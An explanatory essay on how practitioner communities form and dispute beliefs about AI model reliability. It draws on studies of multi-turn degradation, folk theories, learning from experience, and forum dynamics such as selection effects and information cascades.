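# How practitioner communities form and dispute beliefs about the reliability of AI models

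## What are folk beliefs about model reliability?

A folk belief is a belief about how a system behaves that users form and share without controlled testing. It may be true or false. Practitioners, such as programmers, doctors, lawyers and researchers, have to decide when they can rely on the AI models they use in their work. Most of these are large language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text and generate answers. Practitioners seldom have a controlled test of a model on their own kind of work, so they go by their own experience, reports from colleagues and forums, and advice from people they respect.

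One widespread belief is that a model's answers get worse as a conversation gets longer, so the user should start a new one. Product Talk's *Context Rot* states this without qualification and tells readers to start a fresh chat often. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives similar advice in *Best practices*, its guide for users of its programming tool, Claude Code. The guide says that a user who has corrected the model more than twice on the same issue should clear the session, because a clean session with a better prompt "almost always outperforms" a long one full of corrections. It cites what has worked for Anthropic's own teams but gives no figures.

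A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a conversation gradually fills it. Advice differs on how full the window can get before the model becomes less reliable. AI Fire's *Why Claude Gets Worse the More You Explain* says the first mistakes appear when it is 25% full. SitePoint's *Claude Code context management* recommends condensing the conversation at 60%, and *Manage Context* warns against using the last fifth for demanding tasks.

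All of these are claims about reliability, which means how often a model, in a stated setup, gives an acceptable result on a stated range of tasks. Someone who says "Claude is unreliable in long chats" hasn't specified which version of Claude they used, with which tools, on what work, or what they count as acceptable.

Someone who posts that a model forgot its instructions after two hours is offering an anecdote, a report of one or a few uses with no count of the uses that went unreported. A senior engineer who says that long sessions are a waste of time is giving a testimonial, a judgement of a tool's worth based on the speaker's own authority. Neither provides the base rate, which is how often something happens among all cases, reported or not. Here that would be the share of all long sessions that fail, and it would need to be compared with the same figure for short ones. Few people have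 a reason to post about long sessions that end well, so the cases people see differ systematically from those they don't. The resulting distortion is called a selection effect.

A community's beliefs about a model's reliability can still end up roughly right. Calibration is how closely those beliefs match the model's actual reliability, and it can vary from one kind of task to another.

### What controlled tests say about long chats

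Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this belief in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split instructions from existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into pieces, then compared how models performed when given the whole instruction at once and when a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces.

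Most of the loss was in consistency. The models' best runs got only a little worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs grew much wider. Models tended to guess at missing details, offer a finished solution too early and then rely on it. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations, which suggests that the folk belief is right about the symptom but only partly right about the cause. A short chat can also go wrong if the user gives the requirements piecemeal.

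Models newer than those 15 show the same effect. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the same comparison on five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and all five did worse with piecemeal instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by between 0.137 for Luna and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Scores fell least on summarising and fell a lot on database queries and calls to software functions. In medicine, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on clinical questions in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*. Presenting the possible answers in sequence instead of together reduced the models' accuracy and their resistance to wrong suggestions by up to 30% on average.

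The remedy has weaker support than the diagnosis. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that deleting a model's earlier replies recovers part of the loss on maths problems. Li and colleagues tried a similar edit on a wider range of tasks, replaying finished conversations with each earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose by only 0.027, with a gain of 0.223 on function calls and a drop of 0.133 on code. Among tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Anthropic's recommendation is slightly different, since a user who starts afresh also writes a better prompt. Still, the results show that a model's earlier replies are sometimes worth keeping, particularly for code.

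The belief may also become outdated. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to respond to instructions split across several messages as they would to the same instructions given all at once. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. If developers of larger models achieve the same, users who formed the belief in 2025 will be working around a problem that has mostly been fixed.

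### Where the idea of a folk theory comes from

Researchers studied folk beliefs about how devices work before language models existed. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) asked Americans how they thought their thermostats worked. Some held what Kempton called the feedback theory, that the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off. Others held the valve theory, that the dial works like a gas pedal and a higher setting makes heat flow faster. Kempton estimated from small interview studies and surveys that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

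Heating engineers call the valve theory wrong, because the switch inside an ordinary thermostat can only be on or off. Kempton found that the theory still served its users well. It led them to turn the dial up in colder weather, which is sound in houses where the outlying rooms lose heat, and to expect that a lower setting at night saves fuel. One interviewee's husband, reasoning from the technically better feedback theory, insisted that turning the heating down saved nothing.

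Kempton called a theory "folk" if a group shares it and its members acquire it from everyday experience or from each other, whereas specialists take their theories from scientific literature or controlled experiments. A folk belief can therefore be true or false, and which it is can change with the device. *Thermostats mental models and physics* (2013), a blog post revisiting the study, mentions a newer home furnace with a modulating gas valve, which can vary its output much as the valve theory describes.

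Later researchers applied the idea to computers. *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Wash, 2010) identified eight folk models among home users, four about viruses and four about hackers, and showed how people used them to justify ignoring expert advice. *A Comparison of American and German Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Kauer, Günther and colleagues, 2012) repeated the study in Germany and found eleven models, eight of them similar to Wash's.

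Social media users have formed folk theories about systems whose workings the owners kept hidden. Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users for *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016) and recorded ten folk theories of how the site chose which posts to show. Users made plans based on these theories. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 young users for *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), and 89% of them drew on what they had seen on the platform itself. The researchers judged about 61% of the theories open to revision and 29% rigid.

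Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, applies the concept to AI. Lin stresses that "folk" refers to the kind of explanation, not the speaker's sophistication, so an AI researcher can hold a folk theory alongside a technical one. Lin also finds some truth in each of the six misconceptions. "Just autocomplete", for instance, fairly describes the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text, but it is a poor guide to what a finished product can do once it can search, run code and check the results.

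### Four kinds of belief

Practitioners' beliefs about reliability fall into four kinds, and each needs different evidence.

| Kind | Typical wording | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Level | "It can do this" | The success rate on a stated range of tasks in a stated setup |
| Change | "It got worse" | The same tasks in the same setup at two dates |
| Recipe | "Phrase it this way" | The same tasks with and without the phrasing, over many runs |
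| Boundary | "Never use it for that" | The success rate, and a judgement of what a failure would cost |

"Long chats go bad" is a level belief, and it usually comes with the recipe "so start a new one." The experiments on conversation history show that the belief can be right even when following the recipe does harm, so it helps to keep the two apart.

Many recipes concern the context file, which contains standing instructions that a coding agent reads before it works on a project. A coding agent is a model set up to read files, run commands and change code by itself. Anthropic tells users that adding emphasis such as "IMPORTANT" or "YOU MUST" to this file makes the model follow it better. The best test of a recipe is a randomised trial, which assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance so that the condition can explain a difference in results.

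People often justify boundary beliefs with level beliefs. Lin quotes the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, whose policies state that AI tools "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this sentence treats creative and critical thinking as all or nothing, when an author or editor needs to know which tasks a system does and how reliably. A boundary can also be sensible when the level is high. For example, a model that gets 98 out of 100 drug doses right is still a bad choice for writing prescriptions that nobody checks.

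### Why models are hard to judge from use

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. It assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text, and the software around it usually picks among them partly at random. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of tasks of some kind, and 1,000 people each try five. If the tries are independent, about 328 people will see no failures, while about 58 will see at least three. The two groups will disagree about whether the tool works, even though both report honestly. Turning the randomness down does not fully remove the variation. Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their edited conversations with the randomness setting at zero, and in 17 of them the effect of the edit varied across three runs.

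Users may also be unsure whether they are judging the model or the software around it. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that are fixed by training. The software around it, called the harness, sets the model's instructions, memory, tools and effort level. In Anthropic's terms, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Raschka observes in *Components of A Coding Agent* that the same model can seem far more capable in a tool like Claude Code than in a plain chat window. Someone who has tried only the chat window may therefore disagree with someone who works in the coding tool, even if both are using the same model.

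Companies can change the model or the harness in a hosted product and keep the product's name. Researchers who want to compare judgements over time therefore look for a frozen model, one whose weights do not change. Even then the harness can change, a possibility that mattered when Claude Code developed faults in 2026. Harness designers also have to update their beliefs. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that harnesses encode assumptions about what Claude cannot do alone, and that these become outdated as the model improves.

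Moreover, a model's skill in one task is weak evidence of its skill in another, whereas a colleague who writes good code can probably also follow a changing brief. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Grok 4.5 scored highest when it got the whole instruction at once, but Luna's score fell least when the instruction came in pieces. The manner of an answer is no better a guide to reliability. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which human-like touches made a system seem more accurate to users, although its facts were no better.

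Published benchmarks rarely resemble a given user's work, so they don't fully make up for the limits of personal experience. Laban and colleagues note that real users often leave out details and add them later, while most evaluations give the model everything at the start. A benchmark can also reinforce a folk belief. In the "needle in a haystack" test, a model has to find one planted fact in a long document, and many models score almost perfectly. *P6: Context Rot*, a set of notes on a talk about long inputs, describes how such scores seemed to confirm the common assumption that giving a model more material always helps. But the question and the planted fact share so many words that the test mostly rewards matching them. A high score is therefore of little use to a lawyer who needs a model to weigh clauses scattered through a long contract.

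## How does one person's experience become a belief about reliability?

A practitioner who has used a model fifty times without a failure will probably start to trust it. But if the model fails on 1% of tasks, and each task is independent of the others, the chance of fifty uses without a failure is 0.99^50, or about 60%. If 100 people at a firm each use this model fifty times, about 60 will have no failures to report.

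The same formula gives the failure rates that a clean record rules out. By convention, a rate is ruled out at 95% confidence if it would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^50 equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 5.8%, so fifty clean uses rule out only failure rates above roughly 6%. The rule of three approximates the upper limit after n clean uses as 3/n. It works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, so the equation reduces to np ≈ 3.

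| Uses without a failure | Exact upper limit on the failure rate | Rule of three | Chance of this record if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 90% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 5% |

People usually learn less than this from real use, because the formula assumes that the user notices every failure and that future tasks will resemble past ones. After fifty apparently clean uses, someone who notices only half of the failures can rule out only failure rates above about 12%.

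### Why people underweight rare failures

Few people do this calculation, and psychologists have studied how they choose without it. Barron and Erev (2003), in *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*, asked people to choose repeatedly between two buttons without telling them what each one paid. The experiment ran for 400 rounds, according to a later paper, *Description- versus experience-based choice*. In one problem, the first button always paid $3, while the second paid $4 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing. People chose the risky button 63% of the time. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same odds in words in a 1979 study, 20% of people chose the risky option. People who learned the odds by trying acted as if the rare bad outcome mattered less than its probability warranted, which psychologists call underweighting.

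In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested whether this came from learning by experience or from making many choices. They gave each of 100 students three of six problems. Half read the odds. The other half could press the two buttons as often as they liked at no cost, and then made a single choice for real money.

In one of the six problems, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. A user deciding whether to check a model's work faces a similar choice, between the small, certain effort of checking every answer and the rare, large harm from an error that slips through. Among students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled outcomes. Among those who sampled, all 12 who had seen the large loss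 less often than its probability implied took the gamble, but only 6 of the other 13 did.

Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, partly because students sampled very little, pressing a median of 15 times per problem. Small samples tend to contain too few rare events. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a source where an event has a 10% chance, 392 will see it once or not at all, and 323 will see it more than the expected two times. In the experiment, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than expected.

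Recent results also counted for more. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. This bears on a disagreement about why people underweight rare events. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that small samples explain the effect, while Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that small samples are only part of the cause. If small samples were the whole cause, long experience with a model would correct the underweighting. But if people also discount rare events they have already seen, a programmer who once lost a day to a subtle bug may stop checking for such bugs after a few good weeks.

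People may not return to carelessness smoothly. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that after a rare event, people act for a few rounds as if it has become less likely, with a low point about three rounds later. They then act as if it is becoming more likely, with a peak after 12 to 15 rounds. These results come from simple repeated choices, so they are only a hint about how someone uses a model at work.

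### How early failures lead to lasting distrust

Underweighting makes people too trusting of a tool they keep using. An early failure can have the opposite effect, because some people stop using the tool. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Because people repeat what has worked for them, they keep trying an option that looks better than it is, and further results correct their opinion. They avoid an option that looks worse than it is, so they don't get the results that would correct them.

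Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of tasks, and 1,000 people try three tasks each and give up if two or more fail. About 104 people will give up. The other 896 will keep using the model and eventually learn the true rate. If everyone then reports the success rate they have seen, the average will be about 75%, and the error will come entirely from people who no longer use the model.

People can come to underrate an option without giving up on it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that trying it less after a poor start is enough. In Denrell's example, an option's results vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results average above zero, but only once more if they average below. The learner's final average is −0.14 in expectation, and about 59% of learners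 end up with a negative one. If the first two results average +1, the ten later results bring the expected final average down to 1/6, but if they average −1, the one later result brings it up only to −2/3.

Careful reasoning only partly solves the problem. Learners who follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from new evidence, are right on average, but Denrell showed that most of them still end up too pessimistic when results and prior expectations follow normal distributions. The bias fades as people gather more results. Reacting more slowly to early results also reduces it, but Denrell and March point out that people then stay longer with options that really are bad.

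Distrust of AI models can also outlast its cause because companies keep replacing the models. Someone who gave up on a chatbot in 2024 has had no experience since then that could change their mind, even if the failures that made them quit have stopped.

A field experiment shows how a few bad answers can discourage people from using an AI tool. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, showed 905 current or expectant parents real errors by Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions. Other parents had rated the errors as equally useless, but some were more understandable than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Of the participants who saw the less understandable errors, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot instead of a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of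 those who saw the more understandable ones. In the first group, 1.3% went on to use Dewey, compared with 3.3% in the second. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, but the people who stayed away had little chance to find that out.

Laboratory evidence on the same point is weaker. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examines rounds in which an AI recommendation contradicted something a participant was almost sure of and the participant barely changed their mind. In the next round, participants moved slightly less towards the AI's advice, by 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1 after statistical adjustment. Two related measures showed no clear effect.

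### How people generalise from a few answers

Users also have to guess how a model will do on tasks they haven't tried. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such guesses, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then could revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. According to a statistical model trained on the responses, the average chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

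Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance in human hands as the sum of h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)) over all questions x. Here t is 1 if model f answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the share of their use that people devote to question x after forming an opinion of the model. A more capable model answers more questions correctly, but it can also lead people to ask it questions it can't answer. Their example compares a model that can do only arithmetic with one that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Suppose there are 100 questions of each type. A user who correctly sees the first model's limits asks it only the arithmetic questions, and 100% of the answers are right. A user who concludes that the second model can do all maths asks it all 300 questions, and 67% of the answers are right.

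The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models. When wrong answers and missed opportunities mattered equally, people's expectations matched GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When users needed to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392. The gap is small, and the researchers estimated people's expectations with a statistical model instead of asking people about each answer. The models are also several generations old, so the ranking is a poor guide to current models, although the reasoning about h and t applies to any model.

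Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people misjudge which tasks a model can do because they expect AI to find the same things hard as humans do. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of 414 school maths problems, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on harder problems, though this expectation was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's performance. They also lowered their expectations more when it failed an easy problem than a hard one.

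Practice didn't fully correct this. In another of their experiments, 117 people each decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw the result every time. The best policy was to use the AI only for problems that humans found hard. When the AI had a name and other human touches, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

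A newer experiment found less evidence that errors on easy tasks reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, depending on the group, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. The tool's errors followed a simple pattern, which may partly explain the result. Anthis and colleagues suggest that users may accept strange weaknesses if they can clearly see where they are.

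Participants bid less after more errors, but the difference was smaller than it should have been. Someone who cares only about average winnings should bid up to 45 cents if they expect a 90% success rate, and up to 25 cents if they expect 50%. Average bids were 27 cents after one error and 21 cents after five. Some participants may have bid less because they doubted their own ability to write a good prompt, but the small difference between the groups still suggests that they responded weakly to the evidence.

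Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured this weak response directly in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 people work with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. After each of ten rounds per task, participants estimated the chance that the assistant would be right in the next round. They revised their estimates in the right direction, but by only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. For example, someone who puts the chance at 70%, as firmly as if they had seen nine earlier results, should lower it to 63% after one failure. At the rate the study found, they would lower it only to about 66%.

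This does not necessarily conflict with the evidence that a few bad answers drive people away. Biswas and colleagues showed participants the assistant's answer in every round, even when participants had chosen to answer themselves. Participants therefore kept seeing results after a bad start, so the hot stove effect could not operate. Outside the laboratory, a small drop in trust can be enough to make someone close the program and stop seeing its answers.

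Participants also carried their opinions from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher their final estimate was on one task, their starting estimate on the next was about 3 points higher, although the assistant's accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated. The earlier *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. A lawyer impressed by a model's letters may therefore trust its legal research too much.

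### How explanations raise confidence

When users can't check an answer, they tend to judge it by the explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to each estimate the chance that a model had answered correctly on 40 questions, using answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The 122 participants who saw the models' normal explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would rate the right one higher about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, which users don't normally see, would be higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

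The other 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. People trusted an answer more if it began with "I am sure" than if it began with "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones (medians of 115 and 34 words for GPT-3.5), but the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgements were better. So users can interpret expressions of doubt, but the models' normal explanations didn't express doubt where they should have.

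These participants mostly lacked expert knowledge of the questions, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable judged the answers no better. A specialist who can follow the reasoning might do better. Experience with AI seems to help only a little, mostly by making people more sceptical of AI suggestions in general. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with such experience switched to a wrong AI suggestion 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for people without it. But they also switched slightly less often when the AI was right and they were wrong, at 47.1% compared with 51.0%.

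In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems, and the features of an explanation that made people trust it again differed from those that predicted a correct answer. Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time, but when one AI agreed with their mistake, they failed to adopt available correct advice 64.5% of the time. Users can easily mistake such agreement for evidence of reliability, since it gives them no reason to check the model.

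### What personal experience is good for

Personal experience is a good guide to frequent, visible failures on the user's own tasks. If a model fails on 20% of tasks of some kind, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 uses is about 1%, so nearly every regular user will see at least one. Someone who records 10 failures in 50 uses can put the failure rate between about 10% and 34% with 95% confidence. That range is wide but often enough to decide whether to check every answer.

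How easily a person notices a model's mistakes depends on the work. A programmer sees at once that a piece of code doesn't run, but a lawyer may learn that a model has missed an important precedent only by repeating the search. Some benefits, such as time saved, are also hard to see, because nobody observes how long the task would have taken without the model. It is also hard to judge whether a change in how one uses a model helps, because a run of successes can easily follow a new prompt phrase that does nothing.

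Users can learn more from their experience by keeping a count of results, since people remember recent ones better. Deciding in advance how many tasks to try also helps. Denrell's bias arises because people let early results determine how much more they test, and a simple average doesn't have this bias when the number of trials is fixed. A doctor who saves twenty past cases with known answers can test each new version of a model on all of them, even if earlier versions did badly.

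## How do forums turn anecdotes into consensus?

People who maintain complicated machines learned from each other's anecdotes long before online forums existed. By 1984, Julian Orr of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto was studying the technicians who repaired the company's photocopiers (Books In Progress). Xerox officially held that technicians needed only to follow the service manual and use hand tools (Orr and Crowfoot, *Design by Anecdote*, 1992). But in *Talking about Machines* (2016, first published in 1996), Orr showed how much the technicians' success depended on talking to each other. They solved the hardest faults through discussion, often by telling "war stories" about earlier repairs.

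A war story combined facts about a machine with the situation in which someone had learned them. A technician who heard it could compare that situation with the current fault and judge whether the facts applied. Listeners could also take the teller's skill into account, because the story came from "a specific individual, whose competence is known" (Orr, quoted in Cox, *Reproducing Knowledge*, 2007). Technicians also told these stories to amuse each other and claim seniority, so accuracy wasn't their only aim.

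Xerox later built a repair database called Eureka. Technicians submitted fixes, each listing a problem, its cause and a solution, and experts checked them. Cox argues that Eureka left out much of what the stories had conveyed, such as the history of a particular machine. An online forum about AI models can reach as many people as Eureka did, but experts usually don't check the posts, and readers seldom know the person posting.

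An anecdote can be only partly right, even among people who know each other. Orr and Crowfoot's project began when a service manager in Denver described a furnace repairer who talked to colleagues all day over a portable radio. The managers and researchers at the meeting thought copier technicians could also use radios to help each other. Orr then observed technicians for three weeks and found that they liked the idea of radios, but mainly so they could stop borrowing customers' telephones.

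### What programmers look for in a post

Cheng, Wang and colleagues interviewed 17 programmers in July and August 2022 for *It would work for me too* (2022), asking how online communities affected their trust in AI coding tools. At the time, GitHub Copilot had only just become generally available, and Copilot and its rivals Tabnine and Kite mostly completed code as the programmer typed. Newer tools, including coding agents, have since replaced those versions. All 17 participants had already read or posted about such tools online, so the interviews can show how people use forums but not how many people do.

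Experiences that other people shared in communities helped these programmers decide whether to use a tool and for which tasks. The communities' evaluation signals, such as votes, accepted answers and the author's reputation, helped them decide whether to trust a particular piece of code.

Participants found a post about someone's experience most useful if it had four features:

- a vivid account of what the person asked for and what the tool produced, ideally with screenshots or video
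- a realistic task, such as a project with many files, including the points where the tool failed
- a range of languages and tasks
- enough detail about the setup for readers to try it themselves.

The first feature can persuade people without showing how often a tool works. One participant tried Copilot after watching someone use it on YouTube and thinking "that's how it would work for me too". The other features give readers more information for judging the tool. For example, one participant made a point of showing a friend both a complex function that Copilot had written well in one language and the simple web page markup it had got stuck on.

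Posts often lacked the setup details that readers needed to repeat a result. One participant complained that people don't share their code editor settings, and another wanted to copy prompt text from a video. The most helpful posts are also among the least likely to appear, because they take a lot of work. One participant stayed up until about 7 a.m. preparing a video about Copilot.

Missing details cause more trouble with today's tools, because results also depend on the harness, the context file and chance. Someone who copies a prompt and gets a worse answer can't tell whether the original poster was wrong, had a different setup or was lucky. Missing details were already a problem in 2022, when one participant tried to reproduce bad reports before believing them and another was inclined to call a claim misinformation if it couldn't be verified.

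What people read or watched about a tool also affected how they later judged it. One participant had seen a post claiming that Tabnine wrote 20% to 30% of the code in a file, found that it mostly finished single lines, and stopped using it. Another had watched a video that included Kite's failures, so they expected less and weren't disappointed.

Cheng and colleagues then showed mock-ups of new Copilot features to 11 other programmers. In one design, users could see how many people had accepted, edited or rejected the same suggestion, along with their job titles. One programmer said this would definitely increase their trust. Another said that if the code has a bug in their own project, it fails 100% of the time for them, whatever others did with it. A third often rejected suggestions because they were experimenting, so their rejections didn't reflect the quality of the code.

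The researchers conclude that communities can help programmers develop appropriate trust. Their evidence shows that communities change trust, but they didn't measure how well the tools worked for the participants, so they couldn't check whether the changes made trust more appropriate.

### What the number of complaints shows

Forums also show a distorted sample of what happens when people use a model. Suppose people use a model 100,000 times and it fails 1% of the time. If users post about 20% of the failures and 0.5% of the successes, the forum will receive 200 posts about failures and 495 about successes. Failures will make up about 29% of posts but only 1% of uses.

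Suppose f is the failure rate, and people post about a share r of failures and a share s of successes. The ratio of failure posts to success posts is then f/(1 − f) × r/s. If r/s is 40, for example, that ratio is 40 times the true ratio of failures to successes. A reader who knew r and s could calculate the failure rate from the posts, but nobody knows them.

Small changes in the assumptions show why trends in complaints are hard to interpret:

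| Uses | Failure rate | Share of failures posted | Failure posts | Success posts | Failures as a share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 20% | 200 | 495 | 29% |
| 200,000 | 1% | 20% | 400 | 990 | 29% |
| 300,000 | 0.5% | 20% | 300 | about 1,490 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 40% | 400 | 495 | 45% |

When the number of users doubles and each uses the model as much as before, complaints double even though the model is just as reliable. In the third row, the model is twice as reliable, but complaints still rise by half because people use it three times as often. In the last row, people are more willing to complain, perhaps because they read in a popular post that others share their problem. A rise in complaints that Claude has got worse, for example, could come from any of these changes or from a real fault.

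In *How Developers Discuss Generative AI*, Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues (2026) searched the public issue tracker of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, where users report faults and request features. They found 3,168 issues mentioning AI terms from 2024 and 20,278 from 2025. The increase coincided with Microsoft building Copilot's chat and agent features into the editor, so it is poor evidence that the AI became less reliable.

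A forum can also make a model look more reliable than it is. Where people show off what they have built, they may post about a larger share of their successes than of their failures, which puts r/s below 1.

### How early posts influence later ones

The arithmetic so far treats each post as an independent report, but people usually read a thread before they add to it. Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) explains how this can lead a group to agree on the wrong answer, as does *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. An information cascade begins when the opinions people have seen outweigh their own evidence, so they repeat the common opinion whatever that evidence suggests.

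In Banerjee's example, 100 people choose between two restaurants. Public information slightly favours restaurant A, but 99 of the 100 have also heard privately that B is better. Suppose the one person who heard good things about A chooses first and goes there. The second person's private information favours B, but the first person's choice cancels it out, so the second person relies on the public information and also picks A. The third person learns nothing from the second person's choice and is in the same position, as is everyone after them, so all 100 end up at A.

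A forum can work in a similar way. Suppose members want to know whether a new version of a coding tool is better than the old one. Each member compares the two, with a two-in-three chance of getting the right answer. They then post their verdicts in turn, after reading the earlier ones, and go with their own comparison if the evidence is balanced.

The first member reports what they saw. The second does too, because the first verdict can at most offset their own result. If the first two agree, it makes sense for the third to repeat their verdict even after seeing the opposite result, because two results outweigh one. Every later member faces the same choice, because the third verdict added no information. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the process starts again with the third member.

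The first two members are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and otherwise disagree. A cascade starts only when such a pair agrees, so the chance that it settles on the wrong answer is (1/9) ÷ (4/9 + 1/9), or one in five. By the tenth post, a cascade will have started in about 98% of threads.

A single member relying on one comparison would be wrong one time in three. Reading the forum improves on that, but much less than the number of posts suggests. If 101 members made the comparison and voted without seeing each other's verdicts, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. When members can see earlier verdicts, a thread with 101 matching verdicts may contain no more evidence than two comparisons.

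People do behave this way in simple experiments. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Anderson and Holt asked participants to guess which of two urns they were drawing from. Each participant first saw one ball, which had a two-in-three chance of indicating the right urn. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible.

Early upvotes can also lead to more upvotes. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single upvote as soon as they appeared. Those comments ended up with scores 25% higher on average than comments in the control group. Upvotes are therefore weaker evidence than some programmers in Cheng and colleagues' study assumed when they took them as a sign that many people had tried some code and found that it worked. One participant was more careful, pointing out that two or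 three security specialists in the comments may be right when a thousand voters are wrong.

Real threads are less rigid than the model because members can describe their evidence, answer questions and return with new results. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch also stressed that cascades are fragile because they rest on so little evidence. In the example, a member who publishes three new comparisons that all point the other way has enough evidence to overturn the consensus. But those comparisons won't persuade readers who mistake 101 verdicts for 101 independent tests.

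### Can a community share too much?

Cascades occur because people share verdicts without the results behind them, but a community can also settle too early when everyone shares their results in full. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated groups of scientists who had to choose between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist used the method that seemed better, saw their contacts' results, and revised their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Groups agreed sooner when everyone saw everyone's results, but they agreed on the better method more often when scientists had fewer contacts.

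The hot stove effect can occur across a whole community. If everyone hears about a better method's unlucky early results, everyone may drop it. In a loosely connected group, some people don't hear the bad news and keep trying the method.

Suppose ten programmers each try a new tool on five tasks. Its true success rate is 60%, and they know their old tool's is 50%. If they work separately and drop the new tool when it fails on most of their tasks, each has about a 32% chance of dropping it, but the chance that all ten do is only about one in 100,000. If they pool their 50 results and all drop the tool when fewer than half are successes, the chance that they drop it is about 6%. Pooling makes each programmer less likely to drop the better tool, but if they do drop it, none of them is still using it and could discover the mistake.

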